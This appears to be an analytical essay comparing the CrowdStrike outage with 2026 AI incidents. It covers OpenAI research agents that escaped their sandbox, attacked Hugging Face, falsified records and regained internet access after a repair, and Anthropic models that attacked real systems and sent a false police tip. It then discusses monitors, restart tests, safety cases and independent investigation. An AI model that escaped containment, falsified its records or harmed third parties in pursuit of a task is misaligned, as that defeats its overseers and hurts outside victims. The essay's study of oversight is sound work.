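CrowdStrike found a way to repair some machines remotely. On 23 July it added the faulty file to the list of malicious files that Falcon blocks, which could rescue a crashing computer if its network connection was good enough. CrowdStrike did this automatically for commercial customers, but customers on its two government systems had to request it. This may be because governments often want to approve changes to their own systems, but it meant that government offices could easily have waited longer for the repair than commercial customers.

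CISA's part in the recovery was mainly to pass on information. It held online briefings for more than 1,000 representatives of federal agencies, according to its *JCDC’s Industry-Government Collaboration Speeds Mitigation of CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024), which calls the response a success. MS-ISAC, a centre that shares security warnings with state and local governments, emailed them the text of CISA's first alert an hour after CISA issued it (MS-ISAC, 2024). CIS, the nonprofit that runs the centre, published its own guidance that day and revised its description of the outage after hearing from CrowdStrike (*Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*, 2024).

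Relaying the vendor's instructions was useful because criminals were distributing fake ones. CrowdStrike found a fake recovery manual and a fake update, both of which installed programs for stealing information. When fake instructions are circulating, people need somebody they trust to tell them which ones are real.

CISA has only a few thousand employees, so it couldn't have repaired many computers. It could perhaps have sent technicians to emergency call centres that had none of their own. But governments could have done more before the outage, for example by requiring critical services to keep recovery keys somewhere safe and to practise restoring their machines. Governments also buy a lot of security software, and could have refused products that updated every machine at once.

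### Who paid

Parametrix, which insures companies against technology outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. The estimate comes from a model, not a count of actual losses, and it leaves out smaller companies and companies outside the US.

Delta Air Lines was the worst-affected US airline. Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta* reports that it cancelled about 7,000 flights and delayed more than 10,000 over five days. Delta put the cost at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to 2LT International News.

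Other airlines recovered from the same fault much faster than Delta, and the companies disagree about why. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's outdated systems and said the airline had refused their help (CRN, *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*). The Transportation Department investigated Delta but closed the case in June 2026 without seeking penalties (Reuters, *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown sparked by CrowdStrike outage*, 2026). The department had authority over how airlines treat passengers, so the federal inquiry into the flight disruption examined CrowdStrike's customer rather than CrowdStrike itself.

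Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024, accusing it of sending out the update without a staged release, Delta's consent or even minimal testing. In May 2025 a Georgia judge dismissed part of the case but let Delta try to prove gross negligence (Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025)). That claim matters because contracts often limit what a software company owes its customers, and courts are less willing to enforce the limit if the company was grossly negligent. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Delta to get a few million dollars at most. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in March 2026, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in CrowdStrike's annual report.

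Others have done worse in court. A federal judge dismissed passengers' suit against CrowdStrike over their flights, ruling that the law deregulating airlines blocks such claims, and the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in May 2026. The same trial court had dismissed a shareholders' suit that January. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reported that passengers' suits against Delta were still pending in June.

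CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million in expenses from the outage over two financial years, after insurance. This excludes the concessions it offered to keep customers. Even so, customers and their insurers have almost certainly borne most of the losses.

Shareholders sued CrowdStrike on 30 July, but a week later the company still published its root cause analysis, in which it conceded that it should release every rule in stages. That admission was very useful to Delta's legal claim. CrowdStrike may have decided that losing customers by staying silent would be worse than weakening its position in court. It also couldn't have hidden much, because Microsoft and thousands of customers had crash records.

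### Changes since the outage

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values, made the sensor check the length of the list, and now tests every field of a new rule type with a specific criterion. It also releases rules to successively larger groups of machines, pausing to look for problems, and lets customers decide when and where to install them. The staged releases are probably the most valuable change, because they limit the damage from faults nobody anticipated.

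Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, apologised to a House subcommittee on 24 September 2024. CrowdStrike had published its technical explanation seven weeks earlier, so the hearing was more useful for holding the company publicly to its promises than for finding the cause.

Microsoft met security companies that September to discuss safer updates and is developing ways for their products to do more outside the kernel, according to Security Boulevard's *After CrowdStrike Crash, Microsoft Mulls New Windows Security Tools* (2024). Moving work out of the kernel would make a similar crash less likely, but CrowdStrike argues that a strong security product still needs a kernel driver for some of its work. Microsoft's competitors may also worry about depending on it for what their products can monitor. In 2025 Microsoft added a feature to Windows 11 that lets a computer that can't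 start download a fix. If it works well, it could remove much of the manual repair that prolonged the outage.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Recovery should be easier in one respect when a frontier model fails. Most customers use the model over the internet, so the developer can restore an earlier version on its own machines without anyone having to visit 8.5 million computers. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after releasing the update, and the rollback took about a day.

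This advantage disappears if an agent has changed other people's systems. Hugging Face had to rebuild its affected machines and replace stolen credentials itself, and OpenAI couldn't have done that by switching off a model. As businesses give agents more control over their computers, a bad update to those agents could leave millions of machines needing repair, as CrowdStrike's did. The repair could well be harder, because each agent might have done something different and there would be no single file to delete.

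Customers of a withdrawn model may also be less able to recover on their own than CrowdStrike's were. A well-prepared IT department could start deleting the bad file on the first morning. A company that has built its service on a hosted model can only wait for the developer or switch to a competitor, and it can't switch quickly unless it has already tested the competitor's model.

Microsoft's role is also hard to reproduce. Microsoft had its own evidence of the crashes, had the expertise to interpret it and didn't need CrowdStrike's permission. Hugging Face came closest to that position in July 2026, but it couldn't tell from its records whose agents were involved. A cloud company that rents machines to a developer might be able to keep independent network logs, which investigators could at least compare with the developer's records.

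The larger differences are in the fault itself. Engineers could reproduce the CrowdStrike crash by loading the same file into the same version of the sensor. After the repair, they could load the file again and confirm that the machine kept running. CrowdStrike also checked all its other rule types for the same mismatch and found none. An AI developer has no comparable way to search a model's weights for every situation in which the model might attack another company's servers. It can rerun the model many times, but a run without an attack doesn't prove that the next run won't include one.

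Falcon also didn't interfere with its own repair. Its crashes were so visible that customers noticed them within minutes, and it didn't falsify its crash reports or try to return after CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27. The withdrawal permanently stopped the fault from spreading, whereas OpenAI's agents falsified records and were back on the internet two days after the company had repaired Artifactory.

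## Repairing a model and judging whether it may restart

CrowdStrike repaired its sensor by correcting code. But a developer that says it has patched a model may mean any of six different things, several of which leave the model itself unchanged. The speeds below are rough.

| Repair | Speed | What it leaves untouched | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Minutes to hours | The weights, so the model may still ignore its instructions | Businesses can write their own instructions for a public model, and anyone with access can test the effect |
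| Add a classifier or monitor | Days, and longer to tune it | What the model tries to do | Customers can filter what goes in and out, but usually only the developer can read the full chain of thought |
| Narrow its permissions | Minutes to cancel a password, weeks to rebuild a network | The model's tendencies, and any route that nobody has found | Customers can limit their own agents, but need an invitation to test a developer's sandbox |
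| Return to an earlier checkpoint | About a day for a product | Faults older than that checkpoint, and whatever in training caused the new one | Only the developer can do it, though users can compare a product before and after |
| Train it further | Days to months | Situations that the new training doesn't cover | Anyone with enough computing power can retrain an open-weight model; with a closed one, outsiders can only test the result |
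| Retire it | Hours, plus the time to find every copy | Other models that learned from it or trained the same way | Customers can see a product disappear, but can't confirm that an internal model is off |

OpenAI used two of these repairs on the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025. It first changed GPT-4o's instructions, which reduced the flattery within hours, and then restored the previous version of the model. Restoring it worked well because the fault was new and people had used the earlier version for weeks without much trouble. But it didn't explain the flattery, which OpenAI later partly blamed on a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI would have had to change that reward before trying the update again.

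Further training is the only repair meant to remove a tendency from the model, and it is the hardest to check. If the reward depends on what the model writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to stop writing down its plans but still carry them out, which would look to the developer like a successful repair.

### The repair that lasted a day

In its first repair, on 5 and 6 July 2026, OpenAI narrowed permissions. Responders removed the shared login from new research jobs, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and limited the kinds of request that agents could send to it. This seemed to work at first. On 6 July the rebuilt server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. But OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and within a day an agent reached the internet by another route.

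The three rejections showed that the old route was closed, but there might still have been others. OpenAI hadn't changed any of the conditions that made agents look for them. The tests still included impossible tasks and very long runs, and the agents still shared a server.

An ordinary intruder who is locked out of a network has to find a way back in. Here, OpenAI itself put hundreds of the agents back inside when it restarted the tests, so a repair that would have been adequate against a human hacker was much too weak.

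### OpenAI's August plan

OpenAI published a longer plan on 26 August. Some of its measures confine models regardless of what the models try to do. Research jobs may contact only a short list of approved destinations, and the riskiest jobs have no direct or indirect access to the internet. Code that a model writes must run inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer, separate from the real one it runs on), and a second set of network controls works independently of the first. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the services that agents share, searching for security weaknesses with its own models, and expanding its monitoring.

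Other measures are meant to change what models try to do. OpenAI is adding material about unauthorised access and harm to third parties to the earliest stage of training. In reinforcement learning, it wants to penalise misbehaviour across more kinds of task, train models to be honest about what they did, and make them warier of messages from unverified sources. It will also test the alignment of models that it never intends to release, including any that help to train other models. ("Alignment" here means that a model behaves as its developer intends.)

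Outsiders with access could check the confining measures fairly easily, because a tester can try to get out. The training measures are harder to judge. OpenAI says it is expanding or improving most of them, but gives no results from a retrained model. Its most impressive figure, the hundredfold drop in attacks on systems outside the task, came from adding the public product's software and instructions, so it is not evidence of whether retraining works.

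The plan also doesn't list removing impossible tasks, which is surprising given how much they contributed to the breach. OpenAI filled this gap a month later with guidelines that have agents search for defective training tasks and fix them, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

Neither alignment nor security controls seem sufficient alone. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI conceded in November that it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. At that stage it therefore depends mainly on confinement and monitoring. But researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's confinement had already failed once by November, in the escape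 of 20 September, which happened 25 days after OpenAI published the plan. OpenAI has since added two independent layers of blocking.

### Would the new monitoring have caught the breach?

OpenAI claims in one sentence of its report that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but it gives no data to support this.

The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after this system flags a concern.

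That makes "more than a day" slightly odd. A monitor that detected the first escape on 8 July should have given more than three days' warning. OpenAI may have been cautious, or the monitor may have detected the problem only on 9 or 10 July, when the agents were already using other people's accounts and machines.

The September escape is better evidence for the claim, because nobody could have tuned the monitor to an incident that hadn't happened yet. The monitor raised an alert within minutes. But OpenAI was slow to end that run, and an early alarm in July would have prevented the breach only if somebody had acted on it.

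To confirm the claim, an outsider would need several things from OpenAI:

- The monitor as it stood in August, with its alarm thresholds fixed in advance.
- The July transcripts in their original order, with the time of each action, which METR and Redwood never got in full.
- Network logs that the agents couldn't reach. OpenAI says the agents' tampering didn't affect what its monitors see, and an outsider would want to check that.
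- A list of the incidents that OpenAI used to tune the monitor, and some that it didn't use.
- A large sample of ordinary runs from the same weeks.

The ordinary runs matter because a monitor that flagged everything would also have caught the breach. Suppose OpenAI runs 50,000 agents a day and the monitor wrongly alerts staff about 1% of them. At half an hour each, those 500 alerts would take 250 hours of staff time a day. Staff would soon start dismissing alerts without investigating them.

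OpenAI now has people who could carry out this test. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Replaying July's activity through the monitor would be a good early assignment for them.

### Tests for a restart

A developer that wants to restart a model after a serious incident should be able to pass five tests:

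1. **Reproduce the failure.** The developer runs the unrepaired model under the original conditions, in a sealed environment with an imitation internet, until it misbehaves again. If it never does, a clean result from the repaired version means very little. For the July breach, this would require hundreds of agents with a shared server, because a single agent might behave quite well.

2. **Show that the failure is gone in fresh cases.** People who had no part in the repair should write these cases, and some should come from other fields. A model can learn to pass the tests that its developer trained it on, or recognise that it is being tested. The 44 incidents that METR had documented, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, would be a useful source of ideas.

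3. **Check for new faults.** The flattering GPT-4o was itself the result of an attempt to improve the model. A stricter classifier can also create problems, as Hugging Face found when safeguards blocked its analysis of the attack.

4. **Watch a limited restart.** The developer begins with a few short runs that stop automatically if nobody answers an alarm, and adds more only after people have read the transcripts.

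5. **Name who may stop it again.** The developer names someone on every shift, and writes down beforehand what will make them end the run.

The second test needs many runs. If 3,000 runs produce no escapes, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. But a million runs at nearly that rate would still produce almost 1,000 escapes. The developer can therefore justify a small restart with far fewer clean runs than a full restart would require.

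OpenAI has done parts of this. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published in July, describes how the company paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that tests before deployment had missed, then built new tests from those failures. Building such tests is sensible, but tests built from known failures can't also serve as the fresh cases. After the breach, OpenAI decided job by job what could resume, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tried smaller ones.

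The 7 July restart would have failed the first two tests. If OpenAI had rerun the agents on a sealed copy of the repaired network, it would very probably have seen them look for another way out.

### Safety cases and who judges them

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that AI developers could use them too.

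For the July restart, the main claim would have been that agents couldn't reach the internet, and the evidence would have included the three rejected requests. A critic could have asked how anyone knew there was no other route. Somebody would also have had to decide what counted as part of the system. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, warns that if engineers draw the system's boundary too narrowly, they never address some of the risks. A boundary around one agent and its sandbox would have left out the shared server and the other agents.

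On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to predict than aircraft or reactors. The paper reports that a colleague who did not help write the case must write a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. If a new flaw undermines the case, OpenAI should pause every run that depends on that case.

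On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added a safety review at each step as a model moves from research to use by employees, and then to the public. Each review must assess both the model and its safeguards. The first step is a big one because the model gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages and source code. Before public release, OpenAI re-examines the alarms that the model set off during internal use, 日本時事新聞 reports.

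A safety case can still be wrong. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case for the training run that went wrong on 20 September assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption was false, but the second held. Writing them down was still useful, because OpenAI could see which part of its argument had failed and which other runs relied on that part.

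OpenAI's own staff judge these cases. The reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto a run. An internal Safety Advisory Group may also examine decisions, but under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's leaders can reject its recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board ranks above those leaders and can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring.

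Outsiders have less say than OpenAI's managers, who hold the vetoes. The embedded assessors evaluate the company's work but have no veto, and the British government isn't asking for one. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that outside auditors would help much. Nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement with no principled basis while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects companies to continue acting dangerously, with the auditors' approval.

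This is a strong objection to using safety cases to decide whether a new model is safe in general. It is weaker for a restart, where the question is narrower because the failure is known. An outsider can check whether the developer reproduced the failure, who wrote the fresh test cases and how many runs were clean. These checks wouldn't prove that the model is safe, but they could catch a repair as incomplete as the one in July.

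### What waiting costs

Pausing sets a developer back, and competitors may catch up in the meantime. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, and its September stop lasted until 1 October. Westover wants AI development to slow down, but warns that safety cases could delay a company so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

In July, though, the quick restart didn't even save OpenAI time. It gained 12 days of testing, during which many agents were cheating, and then had to shut down far more of its research. Hugging Face had no say in the restart but had to rebuild its servers. A developer that decides alone will tend to restart too early, because it bears all the losses from waiting but only part of the harm from a mistaken restart.

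A government should therefore require an outside check before a developer restarts an internal model that has broken out of its sandbox. The outside reviewers would need the authority to refuse a restart, and a deadline, perhaps two weeks, so that they couldn't delay a run indefinitely. With a public product, the developer should be free to return to an earlier version at once and have outsiders check it afterwards, because customers may be depending on the product. There aren't enough qualified people to examine every restart after a minor incident. But Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, so the company could agree now on who will check the model next time.

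## Who writes the account of what happened

Most people learn about an AI incident from an account that the developer wrote or partly controlled. Even if every sentence is true, the developer can give readers a mistaken impression by choosing which dates to cover, which questions to answer, which records to hand over and to whom, what to call the events and when to publish. OpenAI made most of these choices for the METR and Redwood Research inquiry. The investigators disclosed the terms, so readers can see what difference the choices made.

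### The terms of the METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July 2026. It told Wijk and colleagues that agents first took administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on 13 July. These reasons are sensible, but the window covers only 18 of the 74 days from 8 May, when an agent first attacked Artifactory, to 20 July, when OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. It leaves out May, when a team saw forbidden internet access, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure by 19 July.

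The advice of 27 June to let the test continue falls inside the window, but none of the agreed questions covered it. All seven were about the models, the agents and their task. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. Six of the questions resembled ones that METR had already proposed for inquiries like this. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed. That was a fair question, and the benchmark had contributed. But the investigators could discuss the benchmark's flaws and not the decisions of OpenAI's staff, so a reader could easily conclude that the test was mostly to blame.

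OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' public report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It also limited the report to 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property. The investigators had included more than 100 in their private report to OpenAI, so they paraphrased some of the others. Readers can't tell from a paraphrase, even an accurate one, whether an agent sounded confused or calculating.

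The investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They also worried about deterring future invitations, and this influenced some of their judgement calls. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but outsiders can't tell which passages that worry changed.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope, but the joint release may have made it look independently confirmed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's 37-page report omitted the agents' prompt and contained no code, whereas Hugging Face had published code and evidence from its systems. Wijk and colleagues partly filled this gap by reporting that the instructions told each agent to use only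 the specified vulnerability and warned that it would fail otherwise.

Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw", and will also decide what to do about the findings. They don't blame the researchers, whom they consider among the most respected in the field. Cotra, one of the three researchers, agrees that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies volunteering.

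OpenAI cooperated voluntarily. It invited the investigators back twice, gave them more data when they asked, and let them process text ten times as fast. It also let them publish that hundreds of its agents had joined an attack the agents recognised as outside their task. OpenAI's own report discloses events before and after the investigation window, and is unflattering about the warnings the company missed. But outsiders have only OpenAI's word for much of what happened inside the company. The next developer could set a narrower window, refuse a second visit and still call the investigation independent.

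### How Anthropic described its own incidents

The wording of an account can shape it as much as the dates do. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic judged its models' break-ins to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around a model. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so they mostly mistook real systems for part of the exercise. But Anthropic also reported four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on attacking, and the label is mild for that behaviour.

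A month after its July account, Anthropic gave a harsher one. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blames operational security, but adds two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic was still analysing the incidents and may simply have changed its mind, but many people probably read only the July version.

The number of incidents also rose. For its July post, Anthropic had used AI to search about 141,000 test runs. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it found a set the search had missed, including one of a fourth break-in from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Preparing for the outside review therefore improved the account before the reviewers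 had written anything.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a set of milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). One of its four categories is submitting "a sensitive form on a real website", which is broad enough to cover both an unfinished visa application and a false tip about a murder. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations and some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That may well be right, but readers can't check it with the organisations without knowing who they are.

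An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip on 18 July through a website about unsolved murders, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote, as quoted in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (ABC News, 2026). Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected the tip in late September. *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October. Anthropic could truthfully say that it notified the police soon after finding out, and the police could truthfully say that they heard 81 days after the tip arrived. The police publicly criticised the delay. The public got both versions because the police, as the victim, issued their own statement.

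Some facts can come only from the developer. Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic how often in the past year its internally used models had acted outside their authorised containers. Casar (2026) complained in September that Anthropic's reply didn't address that question or include the logs he had requested. Without a total, readers can't tell whether published examples are most of the cases or a small selection.

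An outsider who has read the private version of a document can notice subtler slants in the public one. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

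Anthropic had much less control over the first account of what Mythos 5 did in the test run by the British AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had the transcripts and published on 4 August, a week after its alarm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, so readers could compare it with AISI's report. AISI also had a reputation to protect, but it wasn't selling the model.

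### The stolen Microsoft key

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. In an explanation published that September, Microsoft said the key had probably ended up in a crash dump (a copy of a failed computer's memory) that the hackers then obtained.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, reported on the case in 2024. It found that Microsoft had no crash dump containing the key and still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that its September statement was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans. The board criticised the company for the delay and concluded that the intrusion had been preventable.

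Microsoft's original explanation may have been an honest best guess. The harm came from leaving it up for months after the company knew it was inaccurate, while customers were relying on it to judge their own risk. Customers couldn't have discovered the error themselves, but the board could because it was questioning Microsoft in private while reading its public statements.

The board had no power to compel evidence, so it depended on Microsoft's cooperation. It also had little protection from the government. It was created under an executive order, and in January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. A public board for AI incidents would need a firmer legal basis.

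### Borrowing from air-accident inquiries

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) makes a manufacturer a "party" to the inquiry to draw on the company's expertise. The company's engineers work in groups on subjects such as the engines or the flight recorders, and an NTSB investigator leads each group. The company may submit its own theory of the cause, but the board doesn't have to accept it.

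Who writes the account matters when the investigator and the manufacturer disagree. After a USAir Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, Boeing suggested that a pilot's use of the rudder might have caused it. In 1999 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that a jammed valve had most likely moved the rudder the opposite way from the pilots' command. Boeing had supplied much of the expertise, but the board decided on the findings.

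Parties also can't discuss the evidence publicly while the inquiry runs. The NTSB removed Tesla from a 2018 crash investigation for publishing information about it, and in 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative material after the company discussed the inquiry into a lost door panel with reporters. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from publishing its own explanation first. It shouldn't silence victims, though, because other companies needed Hugging Face's warning in July, well before any board could have finished its work.

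The board's conclusions can't be used in damages suits, but plaintiffs can generally use the investigators' factual reports. The same division between conclusions and facts would suit AI incidents. Engineers could speak more freely about causes, and a small company that couldn't afford to analyse a thousand transcripts would still have reliable facts to bring to court.

The party system has well-known faults. Around 2000, a RAND study commissioned by the NTSB warned that manufacturers expecting lawsuits have a reason to steer an inquiry, and that the board relied on them too much. It recommended using more experts from universities and government laboratories. Victims' families can't be parties. Final reports usually take a year or more, and regulators may decline the board's recommendations. President Trump dismissed the board's vice-chair in 2025, so its political independence isn't guaranteed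 either.

An AI board would depend on the developer even more than the NTSB depends on manufacturers, because it would have no wreckage to collect. It would need the power to demand records, which the NTSB has and the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked, and it should choose the dates, questions and searches itself. A final report after two years would arrive long after the model was obsolete, but the NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about 30 days. On that schedule, counting from 20 July, a public account of the July breach would have appeared by 19 August, a week before OpenAI's.

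This still seems the best available model for the most serious incidents. Most of its faults are reasons to give the board more money and its own staff, and none is worse than letting the manufacturer write the finding.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Congress hasn't created such a board for AI, so companies have started inviting evaluators in before anything goes wrong. The terms vary widely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describe most of the terms for METR's staff, and OpenAI described its four assessors a month later.

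| | METR staff at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Access | Employee-like, for six people with company equipment and workspace | Limited to an agreed scope for each organisation |
| Control over publication | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require some redactions | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

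*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises the lack of a veto, but a developer with the power to redact can still remove a great deal. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR kept the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October and accepted no payment for it. Anthropic then cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But METR had kept the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much of the argument they are taking on trust.

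OpenAI's assessors have narrower jobs. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert oversight, and they may publicly explain the limits of their work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary, but agrees that it falls short of the promise.

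Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last point weakens the comparison most, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. But Gyges goes too far in denying that METR can be a meaningful check at all. METR's staff told the public about the 1.97 figure, which nobody without access could have done.

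Neither of the two OpenAI assignments is to investigate an incident. If agents escaped next week, the assessors would know the company's systems far better than Wijk and colleagues did on their first day, but they might need OpenAI's permission to look at the logs. The contracts could specify in advance that a serious incident automatically extends the assessors' access to everything connected with it, and that they may publish a factual account within 30 days, whether or not the company has finished its own.

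### Reading a company's account

Until someone else writes the first account, readers can check the company's version in several ways:

1. Compare the first date in the account with the earliest warning that appears in any other source.
2. Look for the decisions that people made. If the account describes only what the model did, find out whether anyone was allowed to ask about the staff.
3. Find out how many runs the company searched, how it searched them and what it would have missed. "We found three cases" means little without this.
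4. Ignore the label and read the actions. "Unintended" and "operational" are judgements, and the company may revise them.
5. Write down when the event happened, when the company noticed, when it told the victims and when it told the public. If one of these dates is missing, ask for it.
6. Read the victim's account as well, and pay most attention to facts that appear in both and come from separate records.
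7. If outsiders contributed, check who chose them, who could cut their text and whether they were free to say that something was missing.
8. Treat "no evidence" as reassuring only if somebody looked in a place where the evidence would have been.
9. Go back after a few months. A company that is still investigating will probably have something to correct, and an account that never changes may mean that nobody has kept checking it.
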